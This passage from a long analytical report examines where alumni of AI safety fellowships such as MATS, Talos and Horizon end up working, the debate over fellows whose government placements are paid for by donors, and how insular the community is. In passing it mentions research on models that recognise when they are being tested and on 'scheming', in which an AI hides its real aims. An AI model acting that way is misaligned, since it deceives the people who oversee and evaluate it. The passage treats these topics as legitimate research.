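Talos's figures are even less precise. Its 58 alumni in AI policy and safety include people at the EU AI Office, the UK institute, the OECD and national parliaments, so presumably at least five work for public bodies. Talos Network also mentions alumni at over a dozen think tanks, which leaves at most 45 who could work for public bodies. The share of all 83 alumni who do is therefore between 6% and 54%. It is probably well below 54%, since some think tanks must employ more than one alumnus. Clay's finding that most fellows still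 in AI safety work for nonprofits also suggests that the share is fairly small.

Some fellows are hard to place in either group. A Horizon fellow in a Senate office does government work, but a nonprofit pays the salary. Others switch groups during a fellowship. Georgetown University's *Alumni Profiles* describes Brian O'Neil, a biosecurity graduate whose Horizon fellowship was to begin at the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, and continue in the executive branch.

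Think tanks also differ in how much they depend on the community's donors. RAND is large and has many sources of income, though Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, which was almost all of its funding. During those years, CSET was a community organisation by the usual definition, even though it belonged to a university and advised the government. Counting its staff as part of government would hide its ties to the community.

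### Why technical alumni go to the UK institute

In a forum comment, probably from late 2024 or early 2025, Kidd wrote that 87% of MATS alumni were interested in working at an AISI and that "several" were already at the British one. Kidd took this as a sign that MATS was recruiting people who were happy to work for government wages.

That reading is a little generous, because Kidd didn't give the question's wording or the number of respondents, and someone can be interested in an AISI but prefer a lab, as many scholars apparently did. Still, the 87% makes it unlikely that a general dislike of government keeps technical alumni out.

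Alumni of MATS, ERA, LASR, Pivotal, GovAI and Talos have gone to the UK institute, while ordinary ministries hardly appear among their destinations. The jobs the institute offers explain much of this, although nobody has published acceptance rates that would show how much easier it is to enter. It hires for research engineer and research scientist roles, which need skills that technical fellowships teach. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for example, advertises work on a team that studies whether models recognise when someone is testing them, and whether their written reasoning reflects how they reach an answer. Many MATS fellows work on evaluations or interpretability, so they could apply with a relevant paper, and some could also get a reference from a mentor at the institute.

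Such a paper is less useful for an ordinary civil service post, which usually pays less than a fellowship. In May 2026, the British science ministry, DSIT (2026), advertised a permanent analyst's job in digital technology and telecoms at £36,735 to £43,020, plus an allowance of up to £6,270 for a relevant master's degree. A new analyst could therefore earn at most £49,290, or about $64,000 at $1.30 to the pound. The winter 2027 MATS stipend is equivalent to $83,200 a year, plus housing, and Anthropic's fellowship pays the equivalent of about $200,000 a year. The civil service job does offer security and a very good pension.

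Low pay may put off fewer alumni than these figures suggest. Before the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked alumni whether they would have accepted $30 an hour instead of $40, and 85% said yes. But low pay is much easier to accept for a few months than for a whole career.

The UK institute also gives researchers some of the freedom they would have elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director there and later its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving recalls expecting to give up technical safety research to advise policymakers, and now calls that "a bad take". Irving found far more scope for independent research than people inside AI companies tend to assume. Friction with the rest of government has also eased, because the institute's good results earned it more freedom to do things differently. Irving's account is likely to be enthusiastic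 because it was written while trying to recruit a successor, but Irving left for family reasons and still advises the institute.

Researchers have good reasons to prefer the London institute to its American counterpart, which has been a much less stable employer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the American center in November 2026 as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By then it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), its officials had also begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

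### What keeps candidates out

The main gap among candidates for policy jobs is knowledge of government. The employers and funders whom MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 said many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, what regulators can do or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They wanted people with direct government experience, because much of what an official needs to know about timing, procedure and relationships is not written down. They also looked for people who could explain technical matters to non-experts, work with opponents and accept partial wins.

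This makes it hard for newcomers to start, because they need government experience to get the jobs that would provide it. The interviewees suggested placing fellows directly in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, which they thought far more useful than a policy project written in isolation. Only a few of the 23 interviews were about governance, so the findings are impressions from a small group. But they fit the way MATS works, since a fellow who spends twelve weeks in a shared office with other AI safety researchers may learn a great deal about models and never meet a legislator's staff.

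Citizenship also limits which government jobs alumni can take. Talos strongly prefers EU citizens because some important jobs require EU citizenship, and Horizon looks for US citizens and green card holders. In international cohorts like those at MATS, many people will qualify to work for only one country's government, which may not be the one where they have most of their contacts.

There are also few posts devoted entirely to AI. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, found that no House member appeared to have a personal staffer who worked only on AI. Most technical knowledge comes from committee staff, and the majority party hires most of them, so their jobs can depend on an election. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, planned to hire the first dedicated AI fellow for the Congress that begins in 2027.

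In Washington, ties to the community or to a lab can now be a handicap. In April 2026, the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, then replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who served in the first Trump administration. Straight Arrow News reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of Burns's ties to Anthropic. A Commerce Department official told The Daily Signal only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Fall has since left the post too.

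By September, the hostility extended to effective altruism as a whole. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to force the military into submission, and that another senior Pentagon official called its ideology "dangerous". Many fellows are not effective altruists, but an official who checks who funded a candidate's stipend may not make that distinction.

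### Placements in Brussels and Washington

Talos and Horizon try to address people's lack of experience by paying for them to gain it. Both train participants part time for a few weeks and then place them with a host organisation.

| | Talos | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Main location | Brussels | Washington |
| Fellows | About 50 a year | 35 in 2026, after more than 80 since 2022 |
| Placement | About 6 months, for selected fellows | 6 months for junior fellows, 12 for others, with a possible second term |
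| Hosts | Mostly think tanks | Congress, the executive branch and think tanks |
| Later jobs | 58 of 83 alumni in AI policy and safety | Over 90% of alumni in policy or government |

Talos Network mostly prepares people for government rather than placing them in it. Of the 13 hosts it lists by name, only the OECD's AI group belongs to a public body. The others include the Centre for European Policy Studies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and SaferAI. Talos blames this partly on its funding, most of which has come from Coefficient Giving. Some public institutions have rules against taking staff funded by a single American donor, or are uneasy about it.

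Talos therefore wants to raise €200,000 from other donors for placements in European government institutions, enough for ten junior fellows at €20,000 each. It says it does not know how much the source of the money matters, but early evidence suggests that it matters for some roles. It is also unsure whether a government placement does more good than one at a think tank. If the source of the money does matter, funding from the community's largest donor has made it harder to place people in government, even though that donor helped train them for such work.

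Horizon has got further into government. It offers separate tracks for the executive branch, Congress and think tanks, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, and a new senior level is for people with about 12 or more years of experience. Grantable, a directory of grants, lists the 2026 pay as $113,000, or $75,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 towards health care. These stipends make low government pay much less of an obstacle, at least until the fellowship ends.

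The Horizon Institute for Public Service says that all its fellows have found placements, but arranging placements is the program's purpose, so what fellows do afterwards is more informative. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gave an early figure of 100% for fellows who had stayed in policy and public service. Grantable's listing puts the share at over 90%, and Horizon now says "a large majority". Some decline is natural as a program grows. All three include think tanks, so none gives the share in government.

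A few cases are public. A fellow with the Senate Commerce Committee later got a full-time job there. Two other fellows, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department's export control bureau, received offers to stay in government. Charlie Mlcek, an economics graduate, became a Horizon fellow with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Mlcek told Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* that no one had previously won a congressional place straight from an undergraduate degree.

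Research on other fellowships suggests that such placements can lead to lasting careers. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* followed more than 2,000 applicants to four American programs unrelated to AI. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than unsuccessful finalists to have a government job in the year after the fellowship, and some difference remained up to eight years after the fellowship began.

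### The criticism of donor-funded fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that build advanced AI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay for staff this way.

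Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Raji also thought that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic, and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff sat on Anthropic's board.

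Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not test applicants' views on AI risk or steer them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, argued that rules for frontier models would cost the largest companies most. Both organisations pointed out that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund fellows in Congress.

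The reply about views was not quite complete. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though the same document welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Fortune (2023) exaggerated when it called the influence covert, since Horizon's website listed fellows and their placements. Outsiders could less easily see who had paid for the placements, and former congressman David Skaggs reasonably asked for full disclosure.

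Politico did not identify any provision that a fellow had inserted into a bill against the office's wishes. Several offices said that senior staff supervised their fellows, and the biosecurity fellow in one of the three offices had little to do with AI policy. But fellows can have influence without defying anyone. An office with no AI expert of its own will probably rely on the one it gets for free, and that person helps decide which risks the senator hears about first.

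More recent criticism has come mainly from the right. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI staff hired under the 1970 law might be serving their organisations' funders. In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* drew attention to fellows' work on limiting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority for such chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had contributed to it. National security hawks also want export controls, so Banks could easily have introduced the bill without a fellow's help.

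The same article contains some of the best evidence against a united bloc. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. Some fellows had published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) extends the criticism to people who were never fellows. Ben Buchanan moved from Georgetown's CSET to the Biden White House and helped design the chip controls. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university, so donors did not fund this work the way they fund Horizon fellows. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly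 worth about $500 million, to his charity, which removes much of the personal conflict of interest, though the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

### Integration, influence or both?

A publicly paid job is good evidence of integration when the employer chose the person for its own reasons. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, had worked with its fellow before spending its own money on a permanent position. A donor-paid placement is weaker evidence because the host gets a skilled worker at little cost, though it does show that the community has access to policymakers.

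In 2023, Politico wrote that researchers close to effective altruism largely dominated British efforts to regulate advanced AI. To the extent this was true, an alumnus could join the British government and still work mostly with people from the same network. But researchers at the UK institute also meet with civil servants, lawyers and national security officials, whom they would rarely meet at a small nonprofit.

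People also move from government into these programs. At least nine of the 28 fellows IAPS selected for 2026 had already been officials or military officers. One, Jack He, had helped set up Australia's AI Safety Institute. Even if these fellows later return to public service, they make the community less isolated by bringing in the knowledge of government that employers said it lacked.

Influence is harder to establish than integration because it requires evidence that someone changed a decision. One modest example is Irving, who was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024, within days of starting at the UK institute. Most alumni in government have probably had less effect, and what they achieve may not last. The Trump administration, for example, rescinded a Biden-era rule restricting chip exports. A permanent government job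 is therefore usually evidence of integration and of an opportunity for influence. A donor-funded placement offers much the same opportunity, but it shows integration only if the government later hires the fellow.

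## Do alumni mostly stay inside the community that trained them?

Most alumni probably stay inside the community if it includes the safety teams at frontier labs. If it doesn't, the placement records are too incomplete to tell. There is better evidence on how the network retains people, and some on whether it makes their ideas too similar.

### Four tests of isolation

An alumnus can be close to the community in some ways and far from it in others. This section asks four questions about each alumnus: who founded the employer, who pays for the work, who the alumnus works with, and where newcomers to the workplace come from. On each question, the alumnus counts as outside the community if the answer is mostly people or organizations outside it.

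Many people are inside the community by some tests and outside it by others. A Horizon fellow in a Senate office has an employer with no link to the community and colleagues who mostly come from politics, but the community's donors pay the fellow's salary. Theorem and Atla AI show the opposite pattern. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety in February 2026 that MATS alumni founded both companies through Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator that backs all kinds of technology companies. A safety researcher at Anthropic doesn't depend on donors either, but may still work with a former MATS mentor.

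The entries below describe typical cases, and individuals will differ.

| Alumnus | Founder of employer | Money | Collaborators | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher on a community grant | No employer | Inside | Mostly inside | – |
| Founder of a start-up with ordinary investors | Inside | Outside | Mixed | Mixed |
| Researcher on a lab safety team | Disputed | Outside | Mostly inside | Mixed |
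| Doctoral student on a university stipend | Outside | Outside | Mixed | Mostly outside |
| Horizon fellow in Congress | Outside | Inside | Mostly outside | Mostly outside |

People within the community disagree about the labs' founders. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post by Kidd, argued that the field should give founders more credit. A commenter asked whether the central examples weren't the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd replied with a list made up mostly of nonprofits, such as Redwood Research, METR and BlueDot.

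The most important test depends on the concern. Funding matters most for a researcher's independence, because a donor who loses interest can end a project. Collaborators and newcomers probably matter more for the variety of ideas.

### Putting a number on it

The E-I index is a simple way to summarise ties of this kind. If *E* is the number of ties that lead outside a group and *I* is the number that stay inside it, the index is

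(*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*).

The E-I index is −1 if every tie is inside the community, +1 if every tie is outside it, and 0 if ties are evenly split. For alumni, the simplest version gives each person one tie, to whoever employs or funds them.

In an invented cohort of 100 alumni, 27 work at community nonprofits, 14 do independent research on community grants, 22 are on lab safety teams, 12 are at universities, 5 are in government and 20 have left AI safety. If the first two groups count as inside, there are 41 inside ties and 59 outside ties, so the index is (59 − 41) / 100 = +0.18. Other definitions of "inside" give very different results.

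| What counts as inside | Inside | Outside | Index | Index without the 20 who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community nonprofits and grants | 41 | 59 | +0.18 | −0.03 |
| The same, plus lab safety teams | 63 | 37 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Every AI safety job | 80 | 20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The same 100 careers can therefore look slightly open or firmly closed. The 22 people at labs are enough to change the sign.

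Alumni who left AI safety count as outside ties, so a program whose alumni all left would score +1, the maximum, without having connected the field to anyone. It is more useful to exclude them and measure how many of those who do safety work do it outside the community. On the narrowest definition, the invented cohort is then almost evenly split. On the widest, the result is −1 whatever jobs people have, so that definition measures only retention.

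Each person reclassified from outside to inside lowers the index by 0.02. If nine of the 12 people at universities turned out to live on grants from Coefficient Giving, the index would fall from +0.18 to zero. Real placement records are far too imprecise to rule out errors of that size.

### Independent research on grants

Independent researchers depend on the community more directly than any other group of alumni. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of MATS fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety. He added that some of them were living on grants from Coefficient Giving or the Long-Term Future Fund, which he considered "a fine situation".

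These researchers have no manager and can choose their own topics, at least between applications. But they soon have to return to the same few funders. A commenter on an article in Transformer, an AI policy publication, argued that researchers who can't fund themselves have to fit their ideas to whatever someone will fund. New organisations are in a similar position. Kidd told Into AI Safety that large nonprofit funders typically start them with three to six months of money.

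Getting a grant also depends on knowing the right people. Kidd said in the same interview that founders need references, and that the field's top researchers are often its top strategic advisers. Many of those researchers are mentors, so a fellow who does well in a program leaves with access to the people funders consult. Kidd can also make grants himself through Manifund, a grantmaking platform, and used it to give $25,000 to Principles of Intelligence, another training program.

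Contacts also help people put up with this way of working. The alumnus who told MATS that independent research was lonely also said that the connections made there had "made a world of difference". Without the community, this person would probably have been less committed to a career in AI safety. For some alumni, then, the network both funds safety work and is part of the reason they keep doing it.

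### Offices, mentors and jobs at the programs

Much of the community's work takes place in a few shared offices. The best known are Constellation and FAR Labs in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which Kidd co-founded. During the spring 2024 extension, MATS started weekly short talks at LISA, and people from Apollo Research and BlueDot also spoke there. One alumnus joined LISA because of MATS and now has friends in several organisations who pass on information.

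Kidd told Into AI Safety that people in these offices learn a lot that nobody publishes, partly because some honest opinions would look bad in public. He called moving to the Bay Area "a no-brainer" for anyone in the United States who wants a technical safety job. The host, Jacob Haimes, who lives in Colorado, asked whether people who can't move are just out of luck. Kidd recommended coming for a three-month program and then taking the contacts home, perhaps to start a local group. He thought remote programs help but can't replace meeting in person. At an online career fair with 300 people, he could have at most 300 meetings, but if the same 300 people were in the Bay Area, each could meet many of the thousand or so others there.

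Access to the offices is restricted, and grantmakers spend time in them. This kind of access helped Kidd, who writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that he would probably have struggled to make the connections MATS needed to grow if he had not attended a workshop in the winter of 2021–22. A researcher with equally good ideas who missed it might have had a much harder time.

Some alumni come back to teach. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research has been both a fellow and a mentor at MATS. Many others supervise projects at AI Safety Camp or SPAR during MATS or soon afterwards, and Kidd says the very best alumni now tend to be MATS mentors. Over two or three years, MATS has also given other programs the names of at least a hundred good mentors it had no room for. This makes sensible use of scarce mentors, but it means someone rejected by MATS may learn from much the same group of people elsewhere.

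Some alumni take jobs at the programs themselves or start organisations that support the field, though Kidd told Into AI Safety that relatively few had done so. Claire Short became a research manager at MATS and founded Athena, a mentorship program for women. Another alum helped start Catalyze Impact, which supports new AI safety organisations. The programs' staff also move within the network. According to Kidd, former MATS employees have relaunched Constellation's Astra Fellowship and now manage Anthropic's outside partnerships on AI safety.

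Kidd's positions show how tightly the programs connect. He runs MATS and lists board seats at LISA and Catalyze Impact and advisory roles at Pivotal and several other groups. He once wrote that he would like to fund an independent evaluator of AI safety charities but that this would be an obvious conflict of interest.

### What alumni say about joining

In MATS's 2024 survey, 63% of respondents said they had met a research collaborator through the program, and 54% had met a mentor or adviser. People from the summer 2023 cohort had typically met six potential collaborators. Peers were among the most important parts of the program for 82%, compared with 72% for mentorship. Still, 46% wanted more connections to collaborators, and 15% had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about.

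These figures show that MATS gives most people colleagues inside the community, but not how many colleagues alumni have outside it. An alumnus could have met one collaborator at MATS and ten in a university department, or could have worked with nobody else since MATS. A survey could easily settle this by asking alumni to name the five people they work with most and say where each came from. The answers would give a proper E-I index for collaborators.

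One respondent reported being "much more 'in the alignment world'" as a result of MATS and expected this to influence major life decisions. Another said MATS was the most significant event in their life apart from reading the Sequences, a long series of essays that shaped LessWrong. A year later, this person thought the effects had been extremely positive in every respect except socially.

At least one respondent, by contrast, said MATS had been slightly negative overall, had left them feeling out of place in the AI safety community, and had slowed their involvement, though they did not blame MATS alone. Such people are probably less likely to answer a survey, so the survey may undercount them. An anonymous reader of Transformer complained that AI safety organisations make newcomers who don't share their pessimism feel "crazy or ostracized". The reader may never have attended a fellowship,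 so the comment is weak evidence about alumni.

### Organisations founded by alumni

Alumni also enlarge the community by starting organisations. About a tenth of MATS alumni have done so, and their organisations include Apollo Research, Timaeus and the interpretability group Simplex.

New organisations create jobs for the next fellows. Apollo has employed alumni of MATS, ERA and LASR, and Timaeus has employed alumni of MATS, ERA and Pivotal. A fellow can therefore train under a mentor from the network, join an organisation that an earlier fellow started and later supervise new fellows. Each step is reasonable, since people who have done similar research are easy to assess and quick to train. But an organisation that grew entirely this way would fail the test about newcomers, even if its founders had raised money elsewhere.

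Outside funding can weaken these ties. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that about a dozen venture capital firms now concentrate on AI safety, and ordinary investors have backed some companies too. The specialist firms may well raise their money from the same donors, so their investment is weaker evidence of independence than investment from ordinary investors.

Investors also want different things from donors. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* predicted that young people encouraged to start AI safety companies would usually end up selling training environments to big labs, which the commenter thought would probably make matters worse. Kidd knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted AI safety. The commenter replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that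 many more would follow. If so, some alumni will become more integrated with industry and less useful for safety, but the E-I index will measure only their integration.

### Selecting people who already agree

Programs can also produce a close community by admitting people with similar values. In its early years, MATS described its ideal applicant as someone strongly motivated to work on alignment, "particularly to reduce global catastrophic risk", as Kidd wrote on the EA Forum.

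Modest pay was part of the screening. Kidd argued that programs should pay less than technology internships, even if their technical standards are higher, because giving up salary is a "costly signal" of commitment and someone who mainly wants money will go to Google instead. MATS cut its stipend from $50 an hour to $40 and then to $30 during 2023, though the first cut was meant to pay for more places. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have attended without a stipend.

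The argument has some force, but low pay also selects for financial security. It is much harder to accept for someone with children or debts than for someone with savings, so some committed people will have to turn the place down. MATS reduces this problem by paying for housing and meals. The pay has also become a weaker test of commitment, since the winter 2027 stipend of $1,600 a week comes to $40 an hour for a 40-hour week.

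MATS has also tried to measure agreement directly. Applicants for the summer 2026 cohort ranked risks from AI, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned analysis that appears to be internal, compares these scores with what happened to about 2,200 applicants.

| Applicants by score | Average score | Share ranked by at least one mentor stream |
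|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Mentors ranked roughly 188 applicants. About 64 came from the highest fifth and 17 from the lowest, so applicants in the highest fifth were about four times as likely to be ranked.

This doesn't prove that MATS rejected people for their opinions. Someone who has studied AI safety probably knows which risks the field takes most seriously and also has more relevant research to show. The score was also only a modest predictor. An applicant whom mentors had ranked outscored one whom they hadn't about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the difference arose before applicants reached individual mentors. But a well-informed applicant who disagreed with the reference order would also score badly, and the analyst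 recommends keeping the question as a "cheap and effective screen". The analyst also mentions a memo in favor of screening more aggressively for commitment to AI safety.

Previous involvement in the community seems to matter less than one might expect. The variety of AI safety activities that applicants had taken part in hardly predicted whether mentors would rank them, and only 12.4% of the fellows in Clay's LinkedIn sample had done an earlier fellowship. Contacts matter more, as *MATS fellow selection* reports that references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other kind of reference.

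MATS, however, states that it "explicitly looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook". It invites technical researchers with no machine-learning experience, as well as policy professionals from fields such as national security and nuclear policy. Kidd has also rejected the idea that university effective altruism clubs are the main route into alignment, calling it "quite wrong" as a description of MATS. But a program can recruit people with unusual careers who still share the community's common worries about AI. Such a cohort would bring new skills and contacts, but less disagreement about what matters.

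Some people inside the community complain instead that trainees absorb too little of its thinking. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, one commenter claimed that half of the participants at the end of a recent MATS program couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd thought this was incorrect, but agreed that fellows now probably spend much more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy. MATS had repeatedly offered strategy workshops and reading groups, but few people had engaged with them. If the commenter is even partly right, MATS now admits many people for their technical ability who have not absorbed the community's traditional arguments, which would ease concerns about uniformity.

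### Does the network narrow the field's ideas?

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) make the main academic version of this criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They argue that it maintains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who reads about AI risk in a student group, chooses a career because of what people say on the forums, and later builds language models at a technology company but still gets ideas from the same sources, including safety papers posted on the forums.

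Ahmed and colleagues think that the spread of such people through industry, universities and policy organisations ensures the community's continuing influence on debates about AI. Placements that pass the tests about founders and money might therefore extend the community's reach without making it more open, which is a good reason not to rely on lists of employers. But the argument is hard to test if members staying together and members dispersing both count as evidence of a closed community. Testing it would require knowing whether alumni change their minds once they work among other people, which is hard to learn from a study of forums, forecasts, papers and prizes.

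Later critiques have taken up the article. One of them, Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, treats this culture as a force behind much current research. The special issue of the journal *First Monday* in which the article appeared makes a related charge against computer science as a whole. A passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* suggests that the interests of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what mainstream computer scientists can say. If so, alumni who move to a computer science department will meet new people but may still find some subjects hard to raise.

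Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives more specific examples. Transformer deserves some credit for publishing them, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Safety researchers often share donors, offices, forums and friends, so a few ideas can come to dominate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, partly blames the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers for the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the individual mechanisms inside a neural network. Researchers in language technology complain that newcomers to the subject ignore mainstream academic venues and rediscover existing methods.

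Funding can spread the community's research interests to universities. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why academics were taking up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." So the number of academic collaborators can grow without the range of ideas widening.

Transformer also quotes researchers who compare work on scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims, with studies of ape language from about 50 years ago. They think both groups were prone to see what they expected. They note that a small, overlapping set of authors from a close-knit community wrote most of the papers on scheming. Drexler, an older researcher in the field, argues that it has become close to dogma in AI safety that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal with a drive to survive. *Ideas for improving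 epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that some newcomers believe AI is dangerous without having encountered strong counterarguments.

MATS's choice of mentors shows how a funder's judgment can spread without direct orders. Kidd told Into AI Safety that he had tried from the beginning to understand how Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made its decisions and to improve on its methods. MATS filled its mentor selection committee with experts the funder consulted or would have consulted, and received more money as the funder came to trust the process. Haimes called this a possible red flag. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving no longer discusses individual choices with MATS, and that some smaller donors are more particular about the research they want. But he also said those donors struggle to find anything worth funding that Coefficient Giving has missed. Coefficient Giving may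 be very thorough, or everyone may be looking for the same things.

MATS says it wants opinions from a range of perspectives within the field of existential safety, which leaves out anyone who thinks the field is misguided. The committee's members are anonymous. When a commenter asked for their names, Kidd answered that anonymity lets members rate their colleagues honestly, as in academic peer review, but that MATS would consider publishing a list of members without their ratings.

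### The case for close ties

One defense of this insularity is that new fields need close ties. For many years few people worked on AI safety, so they came to know each other. Kidd told Into AI Safety that the same thing happens to actors in Los Angeles and bankers in New York. Personal contact also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to assess someone he already knew than a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time when models improve so quickly.

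These are good reasons for training people together, but weaker reasons for alumni to rely on the same contacts years later, when they have their own reputations and could assess strangers themselves. A close network also spreads mistakes as quickly as sound ideas. Kidd estimates that the field still has only 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, but hopes it can become "a much broader church". He also thinks that jobs such as finance and human resources don't require a deep commitment to the mission, so organisations could hire outsiders for them now.

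Another reply is that people in the community disagree far more than its critics suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts for their own views and found them more divided than an outsider might expect. The arguments over MATS support this. One commenter accused it of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment, while Kidd thinks the more practical projects that replaced theirs are the best bets available. But most of these disputes are about how to prevent a catastrophe, and the critics mainly complain that everyone too readily assumes one is likely.

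MATS has also broadened its research. After the winter 2023–24 program, it decided to reduce the dominance of interpretability, whose share of the work has since fallen sharply. MATS now accepts roughly the top 10% of mentor applicants outright and rejects the bottom 40%. It uses some of the remaining places to cover neglected topics, including the possible sentience of AI systems and totalitarian governments' use of AI. Kidd acknowledged to The Cognitive Revolution that the field had tended to crowd into whatever looked best at the time, and called this bad. Labs can change direction too. Google DeepMind announced that it was cutting back some of its mechanistic interpretability work in the same week that Transformer criticised the fashion for it.

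Alumni work for a wider range of employers than they used to. MATS lists employers including labs, the UK AI Security Institute and RAND, which have their own sources of money and their own reasons for hiring, so no single donor could put all MATS alumni out of work. This is a strong reply to worries about funding but a weaker one to worries about insular ideas, because co-authorship studies suggest that safety researchers mostly write with each other, and an alumnus can move to RAND or Google and still discuss drafts with friends from the same cohort.

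## Would alumni have reached the same jobs without the programs?

Many alumni probably would have reached the same jobs, though often later, but no published study can show how many. Most participants were already interested in AI safety when they applied. Rough estimates for two introductory programs suggest that 5% to 10% of participants joined the field because of the program. For MATS and the other late-stage fellowships, almost the only evidence is what alumni believe they would have done otherwise.

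### Selection and effect

A program can have a high retention rate because it changes careers, or because it selects people who would have entered AI safety anyway. Suppose two programs each have 100 participants. The first admits experienced people, and two years later 80 of them work in AI safety, but 75 would have done so without the program. The second admits beginners, and two years later 30 of them work in the field, including five who would have done so without the program. The second program changed 25 careers and the first changed five, even though the first has a much higher retention rate.

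Even those 25 may not all add to the field. If employers would otherwise have filled ten of the jobs with someone equally good, the second program has added only 15 people.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 programs, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, Talos and Horizon, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. That assessment had no comparison group either, but ML4Good plans to add one for its next cohort. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has never published the results.

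Thomas-Walters thinks the most significant number in MATS's 2024 survey may be the 30% of alumni who said they would have attended without a stipend, since people that motivated are the most likely to have found their own way into the field. This is a reasonable suspicion, but alumni may also have given that answer because, looking back, they thought the program had helped them a great deal.

### BlueDot's before-and-after study

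The best before-and-after evidence comes from BlueDot's 2022 alignment course, which admitted 342 of about 450 applicants. BlueDot estimated that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety when it accepted them, based on their CVs or LinkedIn profiles, stated experience and career plans. In early 2024, it surveyed them and searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs of safety work. It concluded that 123 (36%, though BlueDot reports 37%) were by then working roughly full time on AI safety.

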